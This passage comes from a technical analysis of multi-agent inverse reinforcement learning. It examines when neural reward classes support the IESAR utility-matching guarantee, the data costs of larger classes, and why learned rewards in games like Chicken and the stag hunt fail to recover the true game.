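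Other methods add a penalty to the training objective instead. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the size of the reward parameters to reduce overfitting. A penalty leaves every function in the class but weakens the guarantee for expensive ones. Write $\psi(R)$ for the penalty on a reward, and suppose that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

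$$R(\pi^E) - R(\hat\pi) - \psi(R) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every } R \text{ in the class}.$$

Then $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the expert by up to $\kappa + \psi(r)$ under a payoff $r$. This bound is loose for a payoff that requires large weights, even though the network can represent it perfectly.

### Averages of networks

Induced rewards are averages of payoffs, but the average of two networks of a given size is usually not a network of that size. For example, in the game with actions x, y and z, suppose player 1's reward network has one hidden unit and takes as input the feature $f$, which is 0 at x, 1 at y and 2 at z. The network's output must be monotone in $f$, and one unit and a constant can represent every monotone function on the three actions.

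Player 1's payoffs are (2, 2, 0) against L and (0, 2, 2) against R. The network can represent both exactly, as $2 - 2\max(0, f - 1)$ and $2 - 2\max(0, 1 - f)$. But if player 2 plays L and R with equal probability, the induced reward is (1, 2, 1). A one-unit network can't rise and then fall, so the closest one is off by 0.5, and the expressivity condition, read literally, fails.

Petersen and colleagues prove that, for inputs that vary continuously, the set of functions a fixed architecture can represent is never convex (closed under averaging) unless the activation function is a polynomial. For ReLU and several other common activation functions, they also show that the average of two representable functions can be arbitrarily far from any function the network can represent. This happens because, without a limit on the weights, scaling up the two functions increases that distance in proportion.

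None of this harms utility matching, because matching the payoffs against pure strategies also matches every average of them. In the example, a perfect match under (2, 2, 0) fixes the probability of z, and a perfect match under (0, 2, 2) fixes the probability of x, so player 1 must play exactly as the expert does.

The one-unit class contains both payoffs that have to be matched, but IESAR has to return a single reward. Suppose the expert always plays y. Every reward in the class has its maximum at x or z, possibly tied with y, so "always x" or "always z" is optimal for whichever reward IESAR returns. That policy earns 0 instead of 2 against one of player 2's actions, so utility matching fails by 2, the full range of the payoffs. With a second hidden unit, IESAR can return (1, 2, 1), which makes y the only optimal action.

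Behind this failure is an exchange of minimum and maximum. Matching asks for a policy whose worst mismatch, over all rewards, is small. IRL works in the other order, first choosing a reward and then optimising a policy for it. Maximum-entropy methods subtract the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of its randomness, and rely on the two orders giving the same answer:

$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \min_{\pi} \big[ R(\pi^E) - R(\pi) - H(\pi) \big] = \min_{\pi} \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \big[ R(\pi^E) - R(\pi) - H(\pi) \big].$$

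The left side is never larger than the right, and the standard assumption that makes the two sides equal is that the reward class is convex. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren et al., 2018) derives its method with a convex penalty on rewards and also assumes that the learned game has a unique equilibrium. A rule that allows only reward networks of one fixed size is not a convex penalty.

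To see the size of the gap, let the expert play y with probability 0.8 and x and z with probability 0.1 each, and set a generous limit on the weights:

| | Value of the objective | Learned probabilities of x, y, z | Payoff against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first | −0.639 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Reward first, one unit | −0.949 | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Reward first, two units | −0.639 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8 |

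(The one-unit method could equally well return the mirror image, with the same loss against R.)

Real reward networks have far more than one unit. This helps because the average of two networks of width $m$ is a network of width $2m$. Alternating training can also help. If the reward network switches between (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) while the policy changes slowly, the policy in effect responds to their average, (1, 2, 1). The resulting policy may match the expert even when no single reward from the run would reproduce it. Since Theorem 4.2 requires only that the policy match the expert, keeping that policy is safer than training a new one on the final reward.

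### Whether training finds the right function

Utility matching is a claim about the worst reward in the class, so training must find rewards that expose differences between the learner and the expert. If gradient descent misses them, the reported $\varepsilon$ is too small, even when the class contains the payoff in question.

Multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (MA-GAIL), the method of Song and colleagues, trains one classifier per agent, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The agents learn to make the two indistinguishable. When they fully succeed, each discriminator gives every action a probability of one half of coming from the expert and no longer carries any information about rewards.

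Yu and colleagues designed multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL) to avoid this. They give the discriminator the form

$$D_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i} + q_i(a_i \mid s)},$$

where $q_i$ is the current policy and $f_i$ is a learned function made up of a reward and a shaping term. A perfect match, with $D_i$ at one half, now leaves $f_i$ equal to the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, so the reward signal survives. In a competitive game called keep-away, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. According to *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), numerous later methods build on these two.

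Later comparisons suggest that the training method can matter more than network capacity. Haynam and colleagues used the same kind of network for all methods in each environment. In a gem-collecting game where the experts earned 14.42 each, agents trained with MA-AIRL earned 2.04 and agents trained with their own method earned 13.05. In a four-car intersection, the figures were 1.72 for the experts, −1.62 for MA-AIRL and 1.71 for their method. Adversarial methods are hard to tune, and the networks didn't all take the same inputs, but too little network capacity is unlikely to explain differences this large.

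Their method also shows that a network can have enough capacity to represent the right payoffs without enough data to determine them. It fits a joint reward $R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ so that its average over the other agents' current policies equals a learned single-agent reward. With two agents and five actions each, that gives only five equations per state for 25 unknown payoffs.

Zhang and colleagues compared learned rewards with known ones on 500 held-out episodes. In a continuous-action game where one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary pushes it away, the correlation was 0.72 for the first player and 0.34 for the adversary. The held-out episodes came from the same experts, so the comparison didn't test the rewards against new opponents. Zhang and colleagues warn that outside the observed states, the estimates depend largely on regularisation and the network's built-in tendencies.

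Repeated runs don't produce the same reward function either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), a single-agent study of human behaviour, rewards from different runs of the same adversarial method had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.88. The differences could be due to imperfect training or to many rewards fitting the same behaviour.

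A poor fit to the true reward doesn't show that the class is too small, though. The expressivity condition is about which functions a network could represent, and these correlations describe only the one that training returned. Utility matching doesn't require that function to resemble the true reward.

### The Keep-Away experiment

Fu and colleagues' main evidence for neural rewards in a game with states comes from their own version of Keep-Away. Player 1 moves around a plane and tries to reach a landmark at the origin, while player 2 tries to push it away. Player 1's reward depends on its distance from the landmark. Player 2's reward is the reverse, plus a term that draws player 2 towards the landmark. Both players start at random positions in a square with sides of length 2, and the game lasts 25 steps.

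Fu and colleagues first trained expert players on the true rewards until they reached an approximate equilibrium, then recorded their play. Each reward was a two-layer ReLU network that took the state and both players' actions as input, with a limit of 100 on the sum of the absolute parameters. They chose this limit from a range of 1 to 1,000. IESAR then solved

$$\min_{\|\theta\|_1 \le 100} \; \max_{\pi} \; \big[ R_\theta(\pi) - R_\theta(\pi^E) \big]$$

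for each player, taking ten gradient steps on the policy for every step on the reward. To estimate regret, Fu and colleagues continued to optimise each player's policy under the true reward and measured the improvement. The results are means and standard deviations over ten random seeds:

| | Maximum regret | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.011 ± 0.013 | −3.84 ± 0.049 | 0.045 ± 0.035 |
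| Behavioural cloning | 0.032 ± 0.038 | −3.87 ± 0.143 | −0.030 ± 0.142 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 ± 0.026 | −3.94 ± 0.022 | 0.155 ± 0.132 |
| IESAR | 0.067 ± 0.063 | −6.50 ± 1.90 | −0.122 ± 1.66 |
| Random play | 41.3 ± 9.07 | −37.5 ± 13.0 | −4.13 ± 15.9 |

Fu and colleagues regard the three learning methods as roughly equal and call IESAR's result fairly remarkable, since the theory doesn't guarantee it. Calling the methods roughly equal is fair on regret alone. IESAR's regret is twice that of the other two methods, but regret varies widely between seeds, and all three methods have far less of it than random play.

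The returns are harder to reconcile with a good match. With IESAR, player 1 earns 2.66 less than the expert, about 40 times the estimated regret. Changing learned play to expert play one player at a time takes two steps, so at least one step changes player 1's return by 1.33 or more on average. With a matching error that large in a normal-form game, the proof of Theorem 4.2 would guarantee only that the additional regret is at most $3 \times 1.33 \approx 4$, so something other than a close match must explain the low regret.

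The learned players may have settled into a different, less rewarding equilibrium. The game isn't exactly zero-sum, because player 2's reward has an extra term. If it were, two near-equilibria with these regrets could differ in return by no more than about 0.08. Alternatively, the regret estimate may be too low. It depends on gradient descent finding a better policy, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it is approximate.

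The experiment can't confirm the expressivity condition. Keep-Away has states that both players influence, so Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply, whether or not the condition holds. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't use a reward class, also reached low regret.

A network can also approximate player 1's true reward easily. The distance from a point to the origin is proportional to the average length of the point's projection onto lines in all directions. Averaging over eight evenly spaced lines, with two ReLU units for each, gives the distance to within about 1.3%. A network with 16 units could therefore come close to the true reward, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain player 1's 2.66.

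### Testing containment directly

A better experiment would use a normal-form game with known payoffs, so that Theorem 4.2 applies and we can compute every induced reward. We can then test the class before running IRL. For each player, we would train the reward network by ordinary regression on every player's payoff as a function of that player's action, under many opponent strategies. We would record the largest error at any action, because the average error can be small even when the error is large at an action the learned player later favours. Pure opponent strategies are enough for the matching guarantee, but we should include mixed ones if the method has to return a single reward.

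Repeating this with progressively wider networks separates the limits of the class from the limits of training. In the Cournot game, $k$ units are enough to reduce the allowance to $6.25/k^2$, which is 1.56 for two units, 0.39 for four and 0.0625 for ten. If a trained network has a larger error, training has failed to find a function that the class contains. In the auction with continuous bids, the allowance would never fall below the size of the jump.

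A further test, after learning, measures payoff gaps. For players $j$ and $k$ and a sampled opponent strategy $\pi_{-j}$, compute

$$\big| u_k(\hat\pi_j, \pi_{-j}) - u_k(\pi^E_j, \pi_{-j}) \big|.$$

If the class contains the payoff and the reported $\varepsilon$ is correct, this gap can't exceed $\varepsilon$. If the gap is larger, we can hold both of player $j$'s strategies fixed and train a new reward network, under the same weight limit, to maximize the difference in return between them. If that difference is as large as the gap, the original training missed it. If repeated attempts fail to produce a difference that large, the class probably lacks the payoff. In the game with the indifferent player, where player 1's class contained only constants, the gap is 1 and no reward in the class can reveal it.

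Random opponents will often miss the worst case, so the sample should include the experts, the learned players and, where possible, every pure strategy. It should also cover the case $k \ne j$, where a mismatch can be reported as a success. In Yu and colleagues' keep-away game, player 1's return was −6.80 when both players were experts. It was −6.79 when player 1 was replaced with its MA-AIRL version, and −7.37 when the adversary, player 2, was replaced instead. Yu and colleagues count the −7.37 as a good result, because a stronger adversary should lower its opponent's return. For the guarantee, it is a mismatch of 0.56 in player 1's payoff caused by a change in player 2's strategy, although the exact size is uncertain because returns vary by about 0.3 between seeds.

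## What a larger reward class costs

Theorem 4.2 assumes that the reward class contains every induced reward and that the learner matches the expert to within $\varepsilon$ under every reward in the class. Adding functions to the class makes the first assumption easier to satisfy. But $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over the class, so for fixed strategies, adding functions can increase $\varepsilon$ but never reduce it.

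### The cost in observations

Let the class contain every function of a player's action with values between 0 and 1. The reward that best exposes the difference between learner and expert is 1 for each action that the learner plays more often than the expert, and 0 for the rest. The matching error is therefore the total variation distance between their strategies:

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\hat\pi(a) - \pi^E(a)\big|.$$

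Suppose a player has 100 actions, and we have 2,500 independent observations of its play in a normal-form game. The obvious learner copies the observed frequencies. If the expert plays an action with probability $p$, the observed frequency is off by at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on average, where $n$ is the number of observations. Adding these errors over $K$ actions gives an expected matching error of at most

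$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{n}} = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{99}{2500}} \approx 0.10.$$

For an expert who plays all 100 actions equally often, it is about 0.08.

If the class instead contains a single feature with values between 0 and 1, the learner only has to estimate one average accurately, and its expected error is at most $1/(2\sqrt n) = 0.01$. If each of four players has the error for the class being used, multiplying that error by $2N - 1 = 7$ gives a regret bound of 0.70 for the full class and 0.07 for the single feature. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.70 rules out very little. Lowering it to 0.07 with the full class would take about 250,000 observations, a hundred times as many.

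The learner plays the same strategy in both cases. The full class has a larger error because it includes a reward that favors exactly the actions over-represented in the sample by chance. Real payoffs don't depend on the sample, so they are unlikely to match its random errors so closely.

If we know the game, we can therefore do better by using the finite list of payoff functions from the earlier check. With four players and 100 actions each, a player's list has $4 \times 100^3$, or 4 million, functions. For $M$ functions with values between 0 and 1, the expected largest error is at most $\sqrt{\log(2M)/(2n)}$, which is 0.056 here. Because this bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, the bound for 4 million functions is less than six times the bound for one.

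The error also depends on the shape of the functions in the class. If the 100 actions are bids, we can use the threshold functions from the earlier auction example. Weighted sums of thresholds and a constant can represent every function of the bid, as the full class can, but the largest error over all thresholds is on average only about $0.87/\sqrt n = 0.017$. Jagged payoffs require large weights, which multiply the error.

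| Reward class | Expected matching error (upper bound) | Seven times the error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| All thresholds | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| All payoffs in a known four-player game | 0.056 | 0.39 |
| All functions between 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Suppose four bidders in a first-price auction each value the item at no more than 1. As a function of one bidder's bid, that bidder's payoff has a total variation of at most 2, and each rival's payoff has a total variation of at most 1. The regret bound from thresholds is then $(2 + 2 \times 3) \times 0.017 \approx 0.14$, a fifth of the bound from the full class.

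### How the size of a class enters the bounds

Statistical bounds for an infinite class often use its covering number, because the number of members is not useful. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within a chosen distance $\kappa$ of one of them at every input. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyse GAIL, the single-agent method that MA-GAIL extends, and prove that the error due to limited data grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the covering number and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also replaces the number of rewards with a covering number when the class is infinite.

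The factor of ten in the example comes from the difference in covering numbers. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{2500} = 0.02$, 25 values cover the interval from 0 to 1. So 25 functions cover all multiples of a single feature with weights in that interval, while the full class on 100 actions needs $25^{100}$. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore 100 times larger for the full class, and its square root is ten times larger.

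For networks with $D$ layers of width $d$ and suitably limited weights, Chen and colleagues' bound grows roughly with $d\sqrt D$. Doubling the width therefore doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times the data. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives a bound for ReLU networks that depends on the number of layers and the size of the weights, but not directly on the width. Limiting the weights can therefore keep down the amount of data needed, even for a very wide network.

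With continuous actions, the full class is useless at any sample size. Suppose the expert draws its bids from a continuous distribution and the learner repeats the recorded ones. A reward of 1 for recorded bids and 0 for all others gives the learner 1 and the expert 0, so $\varepsilon = 1$ however many bids we record. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for the Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions using only functions of limited slope. In high dimensions, a copy of the sample stays far from the true distribution when the number of samples grows only polynomially with the dimension.

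A discriminator with $p$ parameters has the opposite weakness. Arora and colleagues show that roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the distance it measures. But a generator that memorises that many samples will fool every such discriminator, however much data the discriminator gets. In a game, a reward class with $p$ parameters may be unable to distinguish the expert from a player who only repeats recorded actions. This does no harm if the class contains the payoffs that matter, but otherwise we can infer little about regret from a small matching error.

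### Rates that look faster

Some recent papers prove that errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, but they measure error differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies classes of weighted sums of $d$ features and bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probabilities to the learner's. In a one-step problem where some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, this divergence is about $d/(2n)$ for large samples. With 99 features and 2,500 observations, it is about 0.0198. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, which is again 0.10.

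The paper also proves that, in general, no estimator can avoid the dependence on $d$. The squared error of the learned weights, measured in a way that reflects their effect on behaviour, is at least of order $d/n$.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a rate of $1/n$ for much more general reward classes, even when the expert randomises. The method penalises large rewards and policies that stray from a reference policy, and the rate applies to the objective with both penalties included. To recover the plain matching error, we can shrink a reward by a factor of $s$, which reduces the difference in return by a factor of $s$ but the quadratic penalty by $s^2$. If we ignore the policy penalty, the best choice of $s$ gives a matching error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Zhou and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

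### When a smaller class gives a better bound

A class that misses the payoffs slightly can give a better guarantee than one that contains them all. As shown earlier, if the class misses a payoff by at most $\delta$, the error for that payoff is at most $W\varepsilon + 2\delta$, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With the single feature and $W = 1$, this bound is $0.01 + 2\delta$, which is lower than the full class's 0.10 when $\delta$ is below 0.045. More data justifies a larger class. With 250,000 observations, the matching error falls to 0.001 for the single feature and 0.01 for the full class, so the single feature gives the better guarantee only if $\delta$ is below 0.0045.

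Xu and colleagues prove a single-agent version of this trade-off for payoffs that the class can represent exactly. They bound the learner's shortfall by $W/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of errors, one of which grows with the complexity of the class. A simpler class reduces that error but may need a larger $W$ to represent the true reward.

They also tested the trade-off on three simulated locomotion tasks by penalising rewards that change quickly with their input, which effectively makes the class smaller. Moderate penalties, with coefficients of 0.1 or 1, worked better than no penalty or a coefficient of 10. Removing layers from the network made no clear difference, although in theory it should also have reduced complexity. In another set of three tasks, Chen and colleagues compared a fully trained reward network with one whose hidden layers kept their random initial weights. The fully trained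 network did slightly better, but its training was less stable and took longer.

Both experiments involved one agent and measured performance by that agent's true reward. In a game, the penalty that does best on this measure could be too strong, because it might suppress differences that matter only to other players.

### Mixed strategies

Copying frequencies produces a strategy directly, whereas IESAR returns rewards, which creates a problem that more data can't solve. Utility matching, as Fu and colleagues define it, must hold for every optimal policy of the learned reward. In a normal-form game, always playing an action with the highest reward is optimal, so at least one of these policies is deterministic, but the expert may need to randomise.

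In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for each to show heads with probability 1/2, which gives both an expected payoff of 0. Player 1's induced reward, written as (heads, tails), is (1, −1) against a player who always shows heads and (−1, 1) against one who always shows tails. The expressivity condition requires the reward class to contain both vectors.

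Under the reward (1, −1), the expert earns 0, while the learned player 1 earns 1 if it always shows heads and −1 if it always shows tails. Either way $\varepsilon$ is at least 1, so the regret bound $(2N-1)\varepsilon$ is at least 3. This bound is uninformative because no player can gain more than 2. The regret reaches 2 when both learned players are deterministic, because one of them always loses 1 and could win 1 by switching.

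A smaller class doesn't help. As in the game with the indifferent player, a class of constants gives $\varepsilon = 0$, but the learned players may still be deterministic and have a regret of 2.

The problem gets worse as the expert randomises more. If the class contains every function between 0 and 1, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the expert's most common action. This lower bound is a harmless 0.05 for hunters who go for stag 95% of the time, but 0.99 for an expert who plays 100 actions equally often. Read literally, Theorem 4.2 is therefore useful only when each expert nearly always plays the same action. Fu and colleagues test strong rationality on the game of Chicken, but their test doesn't reveal the problem because the demonstrations come from a pure equilibrium.

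### A bonus for randomness

One repair is entropy regularisation, which gives the learner a bonus for randomising. The learner chooses $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a) R(a) + \lambda H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a),$$

for some $\lambda > 0$. This objective has exactly one optimal strategy, with $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{R(a)/\lambda}$. If the reward is $R(a) = \lambda \log \pi^E(a)$, the objective becomes

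$$-\lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^E(a)}.$$

The sum is a KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^E$ and positive otherwise, so the expert's strategy is the only optimum. In matching pennies this reward is $\lambda \log \tfrac12$ for both actions, so every strategy would be optimal without the bonus. The bonus makes playing each action with probability $\tfrac12$ the only optimum.

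Theorem 4.2 still applies. If we estimate each player's probabilities from 2,500 observations, the expected error is at most 0.02, since the payoffs have a range of 2. The regret bound falls from at least 3 to about 0.06.

The class now has to contain $\lambda \log \pi^E$, up to a constant, as well as the induced rewards. A bounded class can't represent $\lambda \log \pi^E$ exactly if the expert never takes some actions, because the logarithm of their probability is minus infinity. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, one action can be at most $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as another. Hunters who learn from experts that always go for stag would still go for hare at least 0.7% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ they would do so at least 27% of the time, so a small $\lambda$ is better when the experts hardly randomise.

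The repair also removes much of the distinction between IRL and behavioural cloning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the reward class consists of $\lambda \log p$ for every policy $p$ in a family, entropy-regularised IRL is equivalent to fitting a policy from that family by maximum likelihood. When the family contains every possible policy, the fitted policy matches the observed frequencies, with the same error of up to 0.10 for 100 actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a least-squares rule that also selects a single reward, which utility matching doesn't need.

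Freihaut and Ramponi propose using entropy-regularised games to ensure a unique equilibrium. This works for the game that IESAR learns, where each player's reward depends only on its own action, but not for every game. The stag hunt with $\lambda = 0.2$ has one regularised equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag about 99% of the time and another in which they almost never do.

### Averaging over policies

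Another repair keeps the ordinary objective but returns an average of the policies found during training. In matching pennies, suppose the first policy found for player 1 is to always play heads. The reward (−1, 1) distinguishes this policy from the expert's, and the best policy for that reward is to always play tails. Neither policy matches the expert, but an equal mixture of the two does. If training continues this way, each time choosing the reward that best distinguishes the current average from the expert, the matching error is 0 after an even number of rounds and $1/k$ after an odd number $k$.

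Abbeel and Ng's method already returns a mixture of policies, and Zhou and colleagues' algorithm draws one of its policies at random at the start of each episode.

In a game, each player must also draw its training round at random, independently of the other player. Suppose both learned players in matching pennies alternated between heads and tails during training, always showing the same side. If we pick one training round at random and use both players' policies from it, the coins always match and player 2 always loses. Each player still shows heads half the time, as it should, but player 2 could raise its expected payoff from −1 to 0 by ignoring the draw and always showing heads.

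### A class with only the true reward

The smallest class we could use contains only the true reward. This is enough for a single agent with a one-step problem, since the agent can choose the action with the highest reward. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that it is no longer enough with two steps if the learner doesn't know the transitions.

For example, suppose a building has one main entrance and 1,000 side entrances, each with two buttons. One button leads to a room with a prize worth 1, and the other leads to an empty room. The correct button varies between entrances. The learner knows which room has the prize, so its reward class contains only the true reward, but it doesn't know which button leads there from each entrance. On each visit it can learn about only one entrance, either by pressing a button and seeing where it leads or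 by asking the expert which one to press.

Suppose 96% of visits start at the main entrance and the rest are spread evenly over the side entrances. A learner that guesses at unfamiliar entrances is wrong half the time at those entrances. To come within 0.01 of the expert, it has to be familiar with about half of the side entrances. Each side entrance comes up once in 25,000 visits on average, so this takes about 17,000 visits.

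Viano and colleagues prove that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. For any number of states $X$ and any allowed shortfall $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, there is a family of two-step problems, all with the same known reward, such that every algorithm needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ rounds of interaction on at least one of them, even if it can ask the expert what to do in each state it visits. The reward class has a covering number of 1, so a bound based only on the size of that class would miss this difficulty entirely.

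The result doesn't apply in the standard IRL setting, because the learner there knows the transitions and can work out a good policy from the reward. In a Markov game, though, a player's transitions depend on what the other players do, which IESAR has to estimate from the demonstrations.

Viano and colleagues prefer to assume that the learner has a class containing the expert's value function. This function gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and following the expert afterwards. In the building, the value function is 1 for the correct button at each entrance and 0 for the other, so it contains the information that the reward lacks. In a one-step problem, it equals the reward.

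Their algorithm, on-policy value-based imitation (OVI), learns one time step at a time:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what it would do in the states they reach.
2. Choose the value function in the class that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's.
3. Increase the probability of actions to which that function gives high values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

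The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of value functions in the class. This doesn't help in the building if any wiring is possible, because each of the $2^{1000}$ ways to wire the side entrances has its own value function, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to the number of entrances. The assumption saves effort only when values follow a simpler pattern than the expert's actions. In one of the paper's examples, the expert responds to a lot of irrelevant noise in the observations. A two-dimensional class of value functions is enough there, but a class of policies would have to be exponentially large.

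The paper's experiments fit this explanation. In four standard control tasks, the expert's network had 64 units per layer, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64. Methods that predict the expert's actions did well with 64 units but got worse as the network shrank, whereas OVI performed well even with 2.

However, OVI has to be able to question the expert. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with only recordings may need on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ of them, even if its class contains just two value functions and one is correct. IESAR usually starts from recordings, and the recorded players may no longer be available to say what they would have done in other situations.

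## Why a rich class does not recover the game

Theorem 4.2 bounds the regret of learned players who face each other. But we often want a learned reward to predict what a player would do against a new opponent, and the expressivity condition doesn't help with that.

### Chicken

Two drivers approach an intersection, and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight while the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each:

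| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1: Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Fu and colleagues ran IESAR on demonstrations in which driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight, which is an equilibrium. The method returned these rewards:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1's learned reward | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2's learned reward | −0.233 | 0.267 |

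Drivers who optimise these rewards behave exactly like the experts, so their regret under the real payoffs is zero. The reward class is also rich enough if we let each driver's class contain every function of its own action with values between −10 and 1. This class contains both drivers' payoffs against every opponent, the matching error is zero, and Theorem 4.2 holds exactly.

Yet the learned game isn't Chicken. Driver 1 prefers to swerve whatever driver 2 does, and driver 2 always prefers to go straight. In the real game, each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, and there are two more equilibria, one with the roles reversed and one in which each driver goes straight with probability 0.1.

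The difference matters when the drivers meet someone else. Against a driver who always swerves, the learned driver 1 still swerves and gets 0, when it could get 1 by going straight. Two cars that both use driver 2's learned reward do worse. They both go straight and get −10 each, when either could have gotten −1 by swerving.

### One mixture of the columns

If the other driver goes straight with probability $s$, driver 1's induced reward, written as (swerve, straight), is

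$$(1-s)\,(0,\,1) + s\,(-1,\,-10) = (-s,\; 1 - 11s).$$

Driver 1's expected payoffs are an average of the two columns of its payoff table, weighted by the other driver's probabilities. Going straight is better for driver 1 when $s$, the probability that the other driver goes straight, is below 0.1. In the demonstrations $s$ is always 1, so driver 1's behaviour is evidence only about the column (−1, −10), and the other column could contain any values.

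The expressivity condition ensures that the class contains the right reward for every value of $s$, but the data do not link each reward to its opponent. IESAR finds one reward that explains the behaviour at $s = 1$, and anyone who reuses it at $s = 0$ assumes that the two columns favour the same action.

A larger class doesn't help, because driver 2 never swerves in the demonstrations. Even if we give a reward network both drivers' actions as input, as Fu and colleagues did in Keep-Away, its outputs for the case where driver 2 swerves don't affect driver 1's return during training. Those outputs depend on the network's starting weights, its shape and any penalty on its size.

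The gap between the unknown payoffs and what play can reveal about them grows quickly with the number of players. A player's behaviour depends only on the differences between the payoffs of its own actions. If a player has $n$ actions and its opponents have $m$ combinations of actions, there are $(n-1)m$ such differences, but its play against one set of opponents can reveal at most $n-1$ weighted averages of them. For example, if 20 drivers each choose between two roads, each driver has 524,288 unknown differences, and its play against one set of opponents can reveal at most one weighted average of them.

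### All the games that fit

Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed play is an equilibrium. For two hunters who always go for stag, it includes this game:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

(Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium here, as it should be, but so are (Hare, Stag) and (Stag, Hare). A solver given this game might return (Hare, Stag). Under the real stag-hunt payoffs, hunter 1 would then get 3 instead of 4, and hunter 2 would get 0 instead of 4. Another feasible game removes the equilibrium (Hare, Hare), as IESAR's learned rewards do.

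The extra equilibria in the table don't arise in IESAR, because its learned rewards don't depend on the other player's action. Such equilibria can arise when a method learns a reward over joint actions from one equilibrium and then solves the resulting game.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter set, in which every equilibrium of the real game must remain an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this would tell us almost everything we need. Let $d_S$ be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner goes for stag, and $d_H$ the advantage when the partner goes for hare. The two pure equilibria imply $d_S \ge 0$ and $d_H \le 0$. In the mixed equilibrium the partner goes for stag with probability 2/3, and a hunter who mixes must be indifferent, so

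$$\tfrac23 d_S + \tfrac13 d_H = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad d_H = -2 d_S.$$

The true values are 1 and −2. Unless both differences are zero, we now know the best reply to any partner, although we don't know how strongly the hunter prefers it. The data are hard to get, since a record of one group usually shows only one equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general.

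Another approach keeps the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward from it. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* gives the first minimax-optimal rates for estimating this set, meaning the best worst-case accuracy for a given amount of data. The rates cover exact and approximate equilibrium play in both zero-sum and general-sum games.

A set of feasible rewards can still support useful predictions. Suppose we know that driver 1's payoffs in Chicken lie between −10 and 1, and that its payoff from crashing is 9 lower than from swerving when driver 2 goes straight. If driver 2 swerves, going straight can be at most 11 better for driver 1 than swerving. So if driver 2 goes straight with probability $s$, swerving is best for driver 1 under every feasible reward when $9s \ge 11(1-s)$, or $s \ge 0.55$. For smaller $s$, the best action depends on payoffs that the data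 don't reveal.

### Player-agnostic rationality

Fu and colleagues define a stronger standard for learned rewards, which they call player-agnostic rationality. Let $\hat u_i$ be player $i$'s estimated utility function and $u_i$ the true one. The estimate is $\varepsilon$-player agnostic if

$$\Big| \max_{\pi_i} \hat u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \Big| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } \pi_{-i}.$$

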